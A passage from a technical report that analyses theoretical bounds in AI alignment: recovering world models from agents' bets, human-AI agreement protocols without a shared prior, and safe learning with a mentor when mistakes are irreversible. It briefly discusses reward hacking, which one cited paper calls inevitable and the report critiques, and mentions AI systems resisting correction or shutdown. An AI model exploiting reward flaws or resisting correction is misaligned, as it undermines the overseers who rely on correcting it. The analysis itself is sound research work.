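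2t · (average of √(P(1−P)/N)) + δ̄/c + O(1/N),

where c = 4m/(1+2m) and t = √((1+2m)/(1−2m)). With m = ¼, c is about 0.67 and t is about 1.73.

Nayebi emphasises that this bound does not depend on the number of goals. But its usefulness depends on the number of states, S, because the error is averaged over all triples. The probabilities in a row add up to 1, so the average of P over all triples is exactly 1/S. Guessing 0 for every transition, which requires no knowledge of the agent or the environment, therefore gives an average error of 1/S. Since c is always less than 1, the second term of the bound is larger than δ̄. The theorem can improve on the zero guess only if the average regret is below 1/S, which is 5 per cent for 20 states and 0.0001 per cent for a million.

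A better proof could not avoid this requirement. Consider an agent that treats every transition as impossible and always bets "at most k". For a transition with probability P, it chooses wrongly only at thresholds below the median, which make up a fraction of about P. Its average regret over all triples is therefore at most about 1/S. With a million states, this agent does 99.9999 per cent as well as the best one on average. But it places the same bets in every environment, so nobody can learn anything about the environment from them.

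The last term of the bound is about 3.5/N, so the depth N must also exceed 3.5 times the number of states. This condition is partly an artefact, because the rounding errors behind it disappear for transitions with probability 0, which are the great majority in a sparse environment.

The inequality still holds for each transition, because Nayebi averages over triples only in the last step of the proof. If P is 0.5, the agent makes 10,000 attempts, and its average regret over the thresholds for this transition is 1 per cent, the estimate is within about 0.033 of the true value, however large the environment is. A tester could therefore give more weight to common transitions, for instance by drawing the next state from the environment. In a deterministic environment, the agent that always bets "at most k" would then have a regret close to 1 instead of 1/S.

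Weighting by frequency does not help with rare hazards. If an accident has probability 10⁻⁴, an agent that ignores it has an average regret of only about 10⁻⁴ on the goals for that accident. We could infer from an agent's bets that it knows of the danger only if its regret on those goals were lower than that.

### Occasional failures

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) allows for occasional failures in another way. It assumes that the agent's regret on any given goal exceeds some limit with probability at most δ, independently of how the agent does on other goals. The probability of a large error in the estimate then falls exponentially with depth. If the regret limit is 0.1 and the agent exceeds it on 10 per cent of goals, a depth of 700 is enough to estimate all 10¹³ transition probabilities of the large environment to within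 about 0.12, with 99 per cent probability. The required depth grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, but an agent that has never visited part of its environment will probably fail on many goals about that part at once, as the agent that always bets "at most k" does. The bound on the error is also the same for every P, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁴ to within half its value would take a depth of at least 100 million, compared with 80,000 in the original theorem.

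Khetarpal and colleagues' theorem covers only the actions that an agent can usefully take in a given state, which they call affordances. A robot arm can pick up a block with nothing on top of it, but not one at the bottom of a stack. Restricting the model to these actions means the agent has to know fewer transitions. In simulated block-moving tasks, they used a language model to propose such actions and predict their results. With three blocks, a search limited to the proposed actions found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average, while a search over all actions found none within its limit of four. These tests measured search efficiency, not whether a model can be recovered from an agent's behaviour.

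### When the agent cannot see the state

The original theorem assumes that the agent observes the state exactly. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and also allows randomised policies, provided δ is below ½. This limit is necessary for the either-or goals because an agent that chooses every bet by coin toss does at least half as well as the best agent, yet we can learn nothing about the environment from its bets.

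The extension works even if the agent cannot see anything. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all N attempts. Only the initial bet requires knowledge. But random movement can be extremely slow, as in the corridor where a wrong move sends the robot back to the start. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals are stated only in terms of observations, and all states produce the same observation, an agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

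Nayebi instead asks the agent to bet on future observations. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as success. A bet for or against success reveals only whether the probability of success is above ½. The agent therefore chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and the tester repeats this with K lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced. If the average regret is δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With 100 lotteries and an average regret of 0.5 per cent, the typical error is at most about 0.1, however many hidden states there are.

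An error of 0.1 is far too large for rare events. For an event with probability 10⁻⁴, the bound guarantees a better estimate than guessing zero only with more than 5,000 lotteries and an average regret below 5 × 10⁻⁹. Part of this strictness comes from the proof, since an agent that ignores the event completely has an average regret of 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times that limit. Even so, a regret of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is far too small to notice in an ordinary evaluation.

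Nayebi also shows that low regret requires memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but have opposite best bets, each with at least a 75 per cent chance of winning. An agent that cannot tell the histories apart must bet wrongly half the time, so its average regret on such pairs is at least one third. But if only one pair in a million is like this, such pairs can add as little as 3 × 10⁻⁷ to its overall regret.

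## Reaching agreement between a human and an AI about a task

Inferring an agent's beliefs from its bets is slow. If the agent can talk, a person can ask for its beliefs, reply with their own, and continue until the two agree. The best-known bound on the length of such a conversation does not depend on the number of states. A recent framework for AI alignment drops one of that bound's assumptions, and the resulting bound does depend on the number of states.

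### Two agents with the same prior

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, and updates those probabilities using what it learns. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian agents with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their current estimates of a probability are common knowledge (each knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) paraphrases the common prior assumption as the agents having agreed in the past.

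Aumann's theorem does not specify how long the agents have to talk. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) answers this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who want to know the expected value of some quantity f between 0 and 1. They take turns announcing their current expectation. Suppose f = (2x + y)/3, where x and y are fair coin tosses worth 0 or 1, and Alice sees x = 1 while Bob sees y = 0. Alice announces 0.83, and Bob infers from this that x is 1. Bob then announces 0.67, Alice infers that y is 0, and they agree.

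In general, the human's and the AI's expectations are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ after at most 1/(δε²) messages. The proof tracks the square of the current expectation, averaged over the prior.

1. When Bob hears Alice's expectation, he knows at least as much about f as her number conveys. The average square of his new expectation therefore exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two.
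2. If they still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this increase is more than δε².
3. The same holds when Bob replies, so every message that leaves them in disagreement raises the average square by more than δε².
4. The average square cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

For ε = δ = 0.1 the limit is 1,000 messages, whether there are ten states or 10⁹⁰, so the constant is uniform. Real-valued messages could carry a lot of information in their digits, but Aaronson shows that two-bit messages ("high", "medium" or "low") also work. The limit is then 3,072/(δε²), or about 3 million messages for the same ε and δ, and he says he did not optimise the constant.

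The agents only have to agree with each other, which is much easier than being right. The probability 1 − δ is also measured under their shared prior. An accident with a prior probability of 10⁻⁴ is well below δ = 0.1, so the agents can finish the conversation while disagreeing completely about what to do if it happens. Reducing δ below 10⁻⁴ raises the limit to a million messages. If there are D equally likely states and the agents must agree in all of them, δ has to be below 1/D, and the limit grows to about D/ε². Aaronson conjectures that agreement in every state can require a number of bits proportional to the length of the agents' private information.

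### Without a shared prior

A person and an AI system have no obvious reason to start from the same prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, dropped this assumption and extended the problem to N agents and M tasks, each with its own quantity f and up to D states. The current version is Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. In its application to language models, the tasks are objectives such as honesty or privacy, and a state is a prompt or a whole series of actions. All agents must agree to within ε on every task, with an overall probability of at least 1 − δ. The upper bound is

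O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages.

For one person, one AI and one task, the protocol works as follows.

1. Each side starts with a prior and a partition of the states into cells, where a cell is a set of states that this side cannot tell apart.
2. The person announces an expectation of f. The AI rules out every state in which the person would have announced something else, then announces its own expectation, and the person does the same.
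3. They check whether a single prior could have produced the beliefs that both sides hold in all their cells. If not, they return to step 2.
4. If so, both adopt that prior and continue with Aaronson's protocol.

The factor D comes from the loop between steps 2 and 3. Every informative message splits at least one cell, and a partition of D states can have at most D cells, so N agents can make at most N(D − 1) splits. New information may need on the order of N messages to reach every agent, so the total is on the order of N²D messages. In the worst case, the loop ends only when every agent knows the exact state.

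With M = 1, N = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first term is 4D and the second is 1.28 million. The first is larger once there are more than 320,000 states, or about 18 bits per state. The second term is larger than necessary, because Aaronson's bound for N agents has δ where Nayebi's lemma has δ². With Aaronson's version, the second term is M²N⁵/(δε²), or 32,000, and the first term is larger from about 13 bits. At 300 bits, D is about 10⁹⁰. The twenty-token conversations at the start of the report have 10¹⁰⁰ states.

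Much of this communication is needed because the person and the AI announce their expectations. If they can identify the state by pooling their evidence, they can describe that evidence instead. Naming one of D possibilities takes log₂ D bits, so 300 bits from each side are enough for 10⁹⁰ states.

If the person and the AI cannot identify the state from their pooled evidence, talking may not help at all. Suppose there are two states, neither side has any evidence, and the person gives the first state probability 0.3 while the AI gives it 0.7. Their announcements are the same in both states, so neither side can rule anything out. No single prior fits both sets of beliefs either, and the protocol repeats step 2 forever. The published proof assumes that disagreement always produces a surprising message, which is true with a common prior but not in this example. The theorem therefore needs another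 condition, such as that the pooled evidence identifies the state.

Aaronson gives a reason to doubt that rational agents would keep different priors. If two people's priors differ, something caused the difference, and before that they had the same prior. The cause might ultimately be their genes, and it is hard to be confident in an opinion that different genes would have reversed. But this is an argument for giving up one's prior, and the protocol has no step for doing so unless there is a common prior to adopt.

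### What the lower bounds prove

The only lower bound that covers every protocol is of order MN² log(1/ε) bits, and it does not contain D. Aaronson proved the two-agent case with an example in which each agent holds a large number and f is proportional to their sum. Each agent must then send roughly the leading digits of its number. Nayebi also uses a uniform prior shared by all the agents, so the bound does not measure how much more communication is needed when agents start from different priors.

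For one person, one AI and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 13 bits per objective, again ignoring constants. A million objectives would need 13 million bits, or less than two megabytes. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable follows only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, for example one per state. It also requires the objectives to depend on separate evidence. If a million objectives all depend on the same state, agents with a common prior can exchange their evidence once and agree on all of them.

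A second bound covers "smooth" protocols, in which the agents' beliefs must end up no further apart than their priors were. It adds the distance ν between the priors to log(1/ε). Since ν is at most 1 in this result, this at most doubles the bound when ε is at most 1/2.

D appears in the third bound, which is of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits. It applies to protocols that meet two conditions:

- The agents must first establish a common prior, through a set of equations between their beliefs.
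- No single bit may change the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor β. With β = 3, a yes-or-no answer can distinguish two equally likely states correctly at most 75 per cent of the time.

The second condition excludes plain statements of evidence, because a statement that is certain in one state and impossible in another changes the relative likelihood of the two states by an infinite factor. The table assumes one task, two agents, ε = δ = ν = 0.1 and D = 10⁹⁰, and omits unspecified constants.

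| Result | Where it applies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's upper bound | Shared prior | 1,000 messages |
| Nayebi's upper bound | Different priors | 4 × 10⁹⁰ messages |
| General lower bound | Every protocol | 13 bits |
| Lower bound containing D | Protocols that meet both conditions | 4 × 10⁸⁹ bits |

Nayebi says the lower bound closely matches the upper bound for this last class, but the match is less clear than it looks because the lower bound assumes that the agents' cells link the states without any loops. One such arrangement is a chain of 100 states in which the person cannot tell state 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on, while the AI cannot tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on. Each side considers its pairs equally likely and, within each pair, gives the higher-numbered state a probability of 55 per cent. The two priors differ in total by only about 0.2.

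A single prior fits all these beliefs before anyone has spoken. It makes each state 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as likely as the one before. Step 3 therefore succeeds immediately, as it does for any chain of this kind, and the upper-bound argument no longer produces a factor of D. But the constructed prior makes state 100 about 400 million times as likely as state 1, and it puts 91 per cent of the probability on the last twelve states. Agreement "with probability 0.9" under this prior allows the agents to disagree in the other 88 states, to which both originally gave a total probability of about 88 per cent. The two bounds seem compatible only if the lower bound measures probability by the agents' own priors.

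The emphasis on barriers grew between versions of the paper. The first version, from February 2025, examined the conditions under which capable agents can efficiently align with human preferences, and it proved the general lower bound. The retitled version, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, adds the bounds for narrower classes of protocol and describes reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) as "globally inevitable".

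### Agents with limited computing time

So far we have assumed that the agents can calculate any expectation instantly. Real agents have to estimate, for example by sampling states and evaluating f on each. When an agent's true expectation lies on the border between "medium" and "high", no estimate is accurate enough to show which message a perfect Bayesian would send. Aaronson solves this by adding random noise to the messages, which hides small errors. His procedure takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶) but independent of the number of states. He calls it impractical and expects considerable improvements.

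Nayebi extends this procedure to agents without a common prior, and the bound on the time becomes exponential in N²D times a logarithmic factor. For two agents, one task, ten states and a 5 per cent chance of failing to find a common prior, this part of the bound is about 10¹³⁵. The part for reaching agreement afterwards does not depend on D, but at ε = δ = 0.1 it is a number with about 30 million digits. These are upper bounds for one procedure, so they do not show that agents with limited computing power need anywhere near this long.

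Nayebi's paper proves a lower bound for protocols that estimate beliefs from a tree of samples. If two priors differ by ν, such a protocol may need on the order of 1/ν samples to distinguish them. Nayebi then chooses two priors that differ by only about e⁻ᴰ, so the number of samples is exponential in D.

That difference is too small to matter for agreement as the framework defines it. Two priors that differ by ν give expectations of f that differ by at most ν/2, and the agents could treat either prior as shared unless they observed an event with a probability of about ν. The number of samples needed also depends on how rare the event is, and D matters only because Nayebi ties that rarity to D. An accident with probability 10⁻⁴ takes about 10,000 samples to find in an environment of any size.

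Linking these bounds to reward hacking is an interpretation, since no agent in the framework optimises a reward. The interpretation has some support, because sampling misses rare states and the STARC example showed that tiny errors spread over a million states can make the best and worst policies look equally good. But calling reward hacking "inevitable" would require a proof that an optimiser finds the missed states and that the loss there is large.

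### How much agreement does alignment need?

Agreement on the expected value of every available action is enough for a good decision. If the person's and the AI's expected values for each action are within ε of each other, the person will value the AI's preferred action at most 2ε below their own, just as planning in a slightly wrong model loses at most twice the prediction error. This requires comparing one expectation per action rather than one per state.

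However, a person and an AI don't need to agree on the value of every plan to choose the same one. If the person values two plans at 0.9 and 0.2 and the AI values them at 0.6 and 0.4, they disagree by up to 0.3 but both choose the first. An AI that asks the person which of ten actions to take needs 3.3 bits per decision, regardless of D. This approach doesn't use what the AI knows and the person doesn't, and it fails when the person cannot judge the options, but it shows that alignment need not require as much communication as sharing beliefs.

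Nayebi accepts that agents do not always need to agree on full expectations. If f is defined as 1 when a given action is optimal and 0 otherwise, the framework covers agreement on actions. The upper bound still contains D, because the agents build a common prior over all the states. The paper leaves open whether agreement on specific measures of risk would take less communication.

The framework also assumes that everyone is estimating the same f. A person and an AI that want different things have different functions, and they could agree perfectly on the expected value of each and still want different outcomes. Modeling this conflict in the framework requires defining f as something like "how good the person would judge this to be" and treating the person's values as part of the unknown state. Even then, the theorem gives the AI accurate beliefs about those values only if the person's own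 beliefs about them are accurate, and it doesn't give the AI a motive to act on them.

Nayebi defends the idealised setting by arguing that if alignment is hard for perfectly rational agents with noiseless messages, it can only be harder in practice. This argument is reasonable for the general lower bound, but not for the bounds that contain D, which depend on restrictions that a practical system could avoid. It also does not make the upper bound a guarantee for people, because people do not update like Bayesians. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks that useful quantum computers have a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice tells him that her estimate is 90 per cent. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his new estimate to be 90 per cent on average.

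*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids the dependence on D without assuming a common prior. It replaces the priors with calibration, which means that events an agent predicts with 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. The resulting bounds depend on the required accuracy, not on the complexity of the problem. Calibration is a property of a long series of predictions, so this approach provides little information about an accident that never occurs in the series. But it shows that the dependence on D comes from building a common prior and is not a requirement of agreement in general.

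### Fewer objectives and fewer states

Nayebi's first remedy is to agree on fewer objectives, which reduces M but leaves D unchanged. A coding assistant may need only a small set of values specific to its job, and a more general system could start with a few that most people accept. Nayebi proposes corrigibility, meaning that a system does not resist correction or shutdown.

To reduce D, the number of states, Nayebi proposed in a June 2026 talk to "compress" the state space and concentrate on the states that matter most for safety. This would use multi-turn conversations that exploit the structure of the task. If ten yes-or-no features determine everything relevant about a situation, D is 1,024 and the first term of the bound is about 4,000 messages. Learning theorists get a similar reduction when they count a learner's hypotheses instead of the environment's states.

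The saving depends on choosing the right features. If an omitted eleventh feature distinguishes a safe command from a destructive one, the person and the AI can agree on all 1,024 compressed states and still have no guarantee about that command. Adding the feature only doubles D, so the difficulty is knowing to include it. Nayebi suggests adversarial sampling, which searches for dangerous cases, as one way to identify such features.

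## Learning where mistakes cannot be undone

An ordinary regret bound allows a learner to make every mistake at least once. UCBVI, for example, gives a bonus to actions it has not tried, so in the corridor it eventually tries both actions in most cells. This does little harm if a wrong move wastes one step or if each episode starts afresh, but if a wrong move permanently destroys the robot, the learner loses all the remaining reward.

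*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the smallest example, which uses two environments. In the first, a learner receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it picks action a, while action b leads to a trap, here a second state with no reward and no exit. In the second, a and b swap roles. Any first action leads to the trap in one of the two environments, so in at least one of them the learner falls into the trap with probability 1/2 or more. Without outside help, every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least about T/2 after T steps in at least one of the environments.

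Most theorems avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that the learner is reset after each episode, and others that it can always get back to where it was. A third group measures regret from the learner's current state, so a learner stuck in a trap counts as performing perfectly because nothing better is available there. Kosoy points out that algorithms with general episodic guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter.

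### The diameter of an environment

In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner measure how recoverable mistakes are by the diameter D of an MDP. The diameter is the longest expected travel time between any two states, using the best policy for each trip. If the robot can leave its dock, the eleven-cell corridor has a diameter of 10.

The UCRL2 algorithm learns in one continuous run without resets. It keeps a set of all environments that are plausible given the data, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows the best policy for it. Whenever the visit count of any state-action pair doubles, it updates the set and plans again. With high probability, its regret after T steps is of order DS√(AT), up to a logarithmic factor.

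The proof uses D to bound how much more one state can be worth than another. The learner could travel from the worse state to the better one in at most D steps on average, missing at most D in reward on the way, so an error in the estimated transition probabilities reduces reward by at most D times its size. One factor of √S comes from requiring whole rows of probabilities to be accurate, as in the early tabular proofs. Auer and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(DSAT), which later algorithms match up to logarithmic factors. Regret therefore has to grow with the diameter, but only as its square root.

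*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the UCRL2 bound with an explicit constant of 34. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a 10 per cent chance that the bound fails to hold, the bound for the corridor is vacuous until about 630 million steps. For a million states, ten actions and a diameter of 200, it is vacuous until about 2.5 × 10²² steps.

A single trap makes D infinite, because no policy leads out of it. The bound is also weak when escape is possible but very unlikely. If the trap in Kosoy's two-state example let the learner out with probability one in a million per step, D would be a million, and the bound would become informative only after 4 × 10¹⁷ steps.

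The diameter is also infinite when there are states the learner can never reach, which is not necessarily dangerous. *REGAL* (2012) replaces D with a smaller quantity, the spread of state values under the best policy, which can stay finite in such cases. But it still requires a "weakly communicating" environment, in which the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, and this excludes Kosoy's trap. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that even harmless unreachable states can add to regret. A learner that doesn't know whether a better region is unreachable or just very hard to reach has to keep checking, so its regret cannot be logarithmic in T.

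Finite diameter D remains a common assumption. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies the best possible long-run regret, which is a constant times log T, and shows that the constant is at most 16 times the number of state-action pairs times D³, divided by the square of a gap between good and bad policies. A single trap makes D infinite, so this bound becomes infinite too.

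### Surviving with a mentor's help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner cannot undo mistakes but can ask a mentor for help. At each step the learner sees an input, then either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of all T payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run, and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The learner never sees the payoffs, since in reality only the occurrence of a catastrophe is observable.

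This objective is much stricter than low average regret. Suppose a learner's risk is 1/√T per step in a run of T steps. This risk goes to zero as T grows, which is enough for an ordinary guarantee. But at T = 10,000 the risk is 1 per cent per step, and the probability of surviving the run is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For the learner to be about as safe as the mentor, the excess risk summed over all steps has to go to zero. If the mentor is already as safe as possible, this sum cannot shrink during a run. It can approach zero only across runs with larger planned T, because a learner that knows T can be more cautious from the start.

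Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, worst-case regret tends to 1, its maximum, if the number of queries grows more slowly than T. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly does not survive, even though the mentor certainly does.

In the construction, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, but a query in one section doesn't reveal which action is safe in the others. The wrong action carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. With a million sections, the highest risk can be one in two million. A learner that makes 10,000 queries in 100 million steps makes no query in at least 99 per cent of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Its chance of survival is about four in a million.

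If the number of sections were fixed at a million, one query in each would be enough for a run of any length. The theorem lets the number of sections grow with T, faster than the number of queries. It therefore rules out a uniform constant, meaning that no query budget that grows more slowly than T is enough in every environment. In a fixed environment, the mentor must answer about one query per unrelated region, just as a tabular learner needs separate samples for each row.

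### What makes survival possible

The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. For two actions, the class's complexity, d, has two standard measures. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary who chooses the inputs can force on the best possible learner. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class allows every combination of actions. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be "σ-smooth", meaning that no region comes up more than 1/σ times as often as under a fixed baseline distribution.

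Both the impossibility theorem and the positive result also assume "local generalization". Under this assumption, if the agent copies the mentor's action for one input at another, its probability of survival differs from what the right action would give by at most L times the distance between the inputs.

The learner then works as follows.

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, draws one policy at random according to the weights, and notes the action it proposes.
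2. On a small random share of steps it queries the mentor, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise it looks for the nearest earlier input at which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that input is further away than a threshold, the learner asks. If not, it takes the action.

The second step limits the number of mistakes, and the third limits how dangerous each one can be. For inputs with n dimensions, total regret is of order (dL/σ)T^(−1/(2n+1)), times a logarithm. The number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), times a factor that depends on d, σ and the size of the input space. Both the regret and the share of steps with a query go to zero, but slowly. With ten dimensions, the factor T^(−1/21) in the regret bound halves only when the run becomes about two million (2²¹) times longer.

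### From survival to reward

A surgical robot that never operates is safe but useless. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether a learner could also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP with irreversible actions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, even with infinitely many states. They compare the learner's reward with the mentor's reward in a separate run from the same starting state, so a learner that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing its best there. The proof has three reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

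1. Start with a method that sees the right action after every step and makes at most R mistakes. If it sees the right action on only k of T steps on average, chosen at random, it makes at most (T/k)R mistakes on average.
2. Add the distance check with threshold ε. Each remaining mistake adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total excess risk is at most Lε(T/k)R.
3. Assume that transition probabilities also vary gradually with distance. The excess risk can then stand for the chance that a wrong action takes the learner somewhere the mentor would not have gone. One such diversion can cost the reward of all T steps, so the expected loss is at most about T times the excess risk.

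For a class of Littlestone dimension d, R is exactly d. With the values of k and ε that Plaut and colleagues choose, the excess risk is at most LdT^(−1/(2n+2)), with no hidden constant. The loss, as a fraction of the maximum total reward, is at most the same expression plus a much smaller term. The table assumes L = 1 and d = 10.

| Dimensions (n) | Steps before the bound falls below 1 | Steps before it falls to 1 per cent | Random queries by then |
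|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10¹² | 10⁹ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 10¹² | 10³⁶ | 10³³ |
| 10 | 10²² | 10⁶⁶ | 10⁶³ |

Part of this growth comes from choosing k and ε for a good rate as T tends to infinity. Other values can do much better for a run of known length. For example, with one dimension and two actions, if the learner queries at random on 5 per cent of steps and uses a threshold of 0.00005, the same inequality guarantees an excess risk of at most 1 per cent. Random queries and unfamiliar states together then make up about a tenth of an 800,000-step run over a space of length 1.

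The dependence on dimension is harder to remove. The number of requests caused by unfamiliar states is at most of order A(W/ε)ⁿ, where W is the largest distance between the states visited. With ten dimensions, W = 1 and the same threshold, this bound is about 10⁴³. It replaces S with the number of small regions needed to cover the states, which can be just as large in a large space. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could reduce the burden on the mentor. They do not prove that exponential growth in n is unavoidable, although an earlier bound for environments without traps has the same exponent.

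### Which states resemble each other

The learner needs only an oracle that gives the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant state in which it has asked for help. It does not have to know L or how to represent a state as a list of numbers, but a representation with a reasonable L must exist, and the distances must be correct for it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a representation that records only size may violate the assumption, so a suitable one must place the two spots further apart.

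The guarantee depends heavily on this assumption. If two shell commands are only 0.001 apart, and what the mentor would do with one is certain to be fatal with the other, then L is at least 1,000. In two dimensions, this raises the number of steps needed for a 1 per cent guarantee from 10¹⁸ to 10³⁶. If all states were instead placed equally far apart, L would be small, but no state would resemble any other, so the learner would have to ask the mentor in every one of the S states. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect distance oracle is comparable to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

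The regret bound can also depend on the number of states, S, through d and σ. If there are two actions and the mentor might follow any rule for choosing between them in each state, the VC and Littlestone dimensions both equal S. The set of rules that brake whenever a sensor reading exceeds some unknown level has a VC dimension of 1. Its Littlestone dimension is 19 for a million possible readings and infinite for a continuous range, so the continuous case requires using the VC dimension and assuming smoothness. But if transitions are deterministic and can lead to any of S states, the baseline distribution must give each state a probability of at least σ. The factor 1/σ in the regret bound is then at least S.

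### Delegating when safety is uncertain

Delegative reinforcement learning, which Kosoy analyses, replaces distances between states with explicit hypotheses. The learner starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how an advisor behaves in it, and one of which is true. The advisor must satisfy two conditions in every state. It never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and it takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the distance threshold.)

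1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, the learner draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor could take that action according to every hypothesis still under consideration. If so, it acts.
3. If not, it delegates. The advisor acts, and the learner updates its beliefs using both the advisor's choice and the outcome.
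4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the two-state example, the learner might draw the hypothesis that a is safe. Under the other hypothesis, the advisor would never choose a, so the learner delegates. The advisor picks a, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the learner needs no further help. As long as the true hypothesis has not been discarded, the learner takes only actions that the advisor might have taken, and none of these is a trap. The remaining danger is that the learner discards the true hypothesis by accident, which the threshold makes unlikely.

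Let τ measure how costly a non-fatal mistake can be, averaged over the hypotheses. It is at most roughly the mixing time, which is how long the environment takes to forget its starting state under the best policy. For a large enough discount factor, regret as a fraction of the maximum return is at most a constant times

[N⁶ ln N · (1/ε + A)(τ + 1)(1−γ)]^(1/4).

The size of the environment enters this bound through N and τ. The number of states, S, does not appear in the theorem, although Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as linear in it. With A = 2, ε = 0.1, τ = 9 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound is vacuous up to a discount horizon of 280 million steps for ten hypotheses, and 8 × 10²⁰ steps for a thousand. Suppose that in each of the ten cells before the dock, one of two actions destroys the robot. There are then 1,024 possible patterns, so roughly the second figure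 applies, even though ten delegations would reveal the entire pattern.

Much of the gap comes from requiring a guarantee for every hypothesis. Averaging regret over equally likely hypotheses replaces N⁶ with N² and reduces the horizon for a thousand hypotheses to about 800 million steps. But each additional cell doubles N, so a bound that is polynomial in N is exponential in the length of the corridor. Kosoy expects, but has not proved, that a bound for this setting could instead depend on the dimension of the hypothesis class, which can be small even when N is large.

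### Michael Cohen's objection

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) gives an earlier version of the result. One of its proofs assumes "without loss of generality" that all states are reachable from the starting state, and discards any that aren't. Michael Cohen, who has also worked on agents that learn from a mentor, objected that this might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to cover only ergodic environments, in which every state stays reachable. The discussion under the post contains no answer to his objection.

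The line does not appear to have that consequence, because a state can be reachable from the start without the start being reachable from it. In the two-state example, the learner can reach the trap in one step, so the proof keeps both states, and the learner still cannot leave the trap. The assumption removes only states that the learner can never reach. If only one state remains, the learner could never have left it.

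Cohen also questioned a remark in the post that standard regret bounds apply only to episodes. His objection had merit, since UCRL2 has a bound for one continuous run. The 2019 paper says instead that most bounds assume either episodes or an environment without traps.

### What the mentor has to provide

Plaut and colleagues' learner does about as well as its mentor, who may be mediocre. Kosoy's learner approaches the best possible performance, even if its advisor chooses an optimal action only one time in ten, but the guarantee requires that the advisor have no chance of entering a trap. If the advisor has even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking a fatal action, the learner's check classifies that action as safe, and the learner may then take it much more often than the advisor would.

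The two learners' need for help also grows differently. In Kosoy's bound, the number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the discount horizon, but as N^1.5 times a logarithmic factor. Plaut and colleagues' learner asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, but its total number of requests grows almost in proportion to T when there are many dimensions. An environment with more unrelated regions thus requires more answers for Plaut and colleagues' learner and more hypotheses for Kosoy's. Kosoy's condition on optimal actions can also become harder to meet, because ε has to hold in every state. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 in the example above makes the required horizon 84 times as long.

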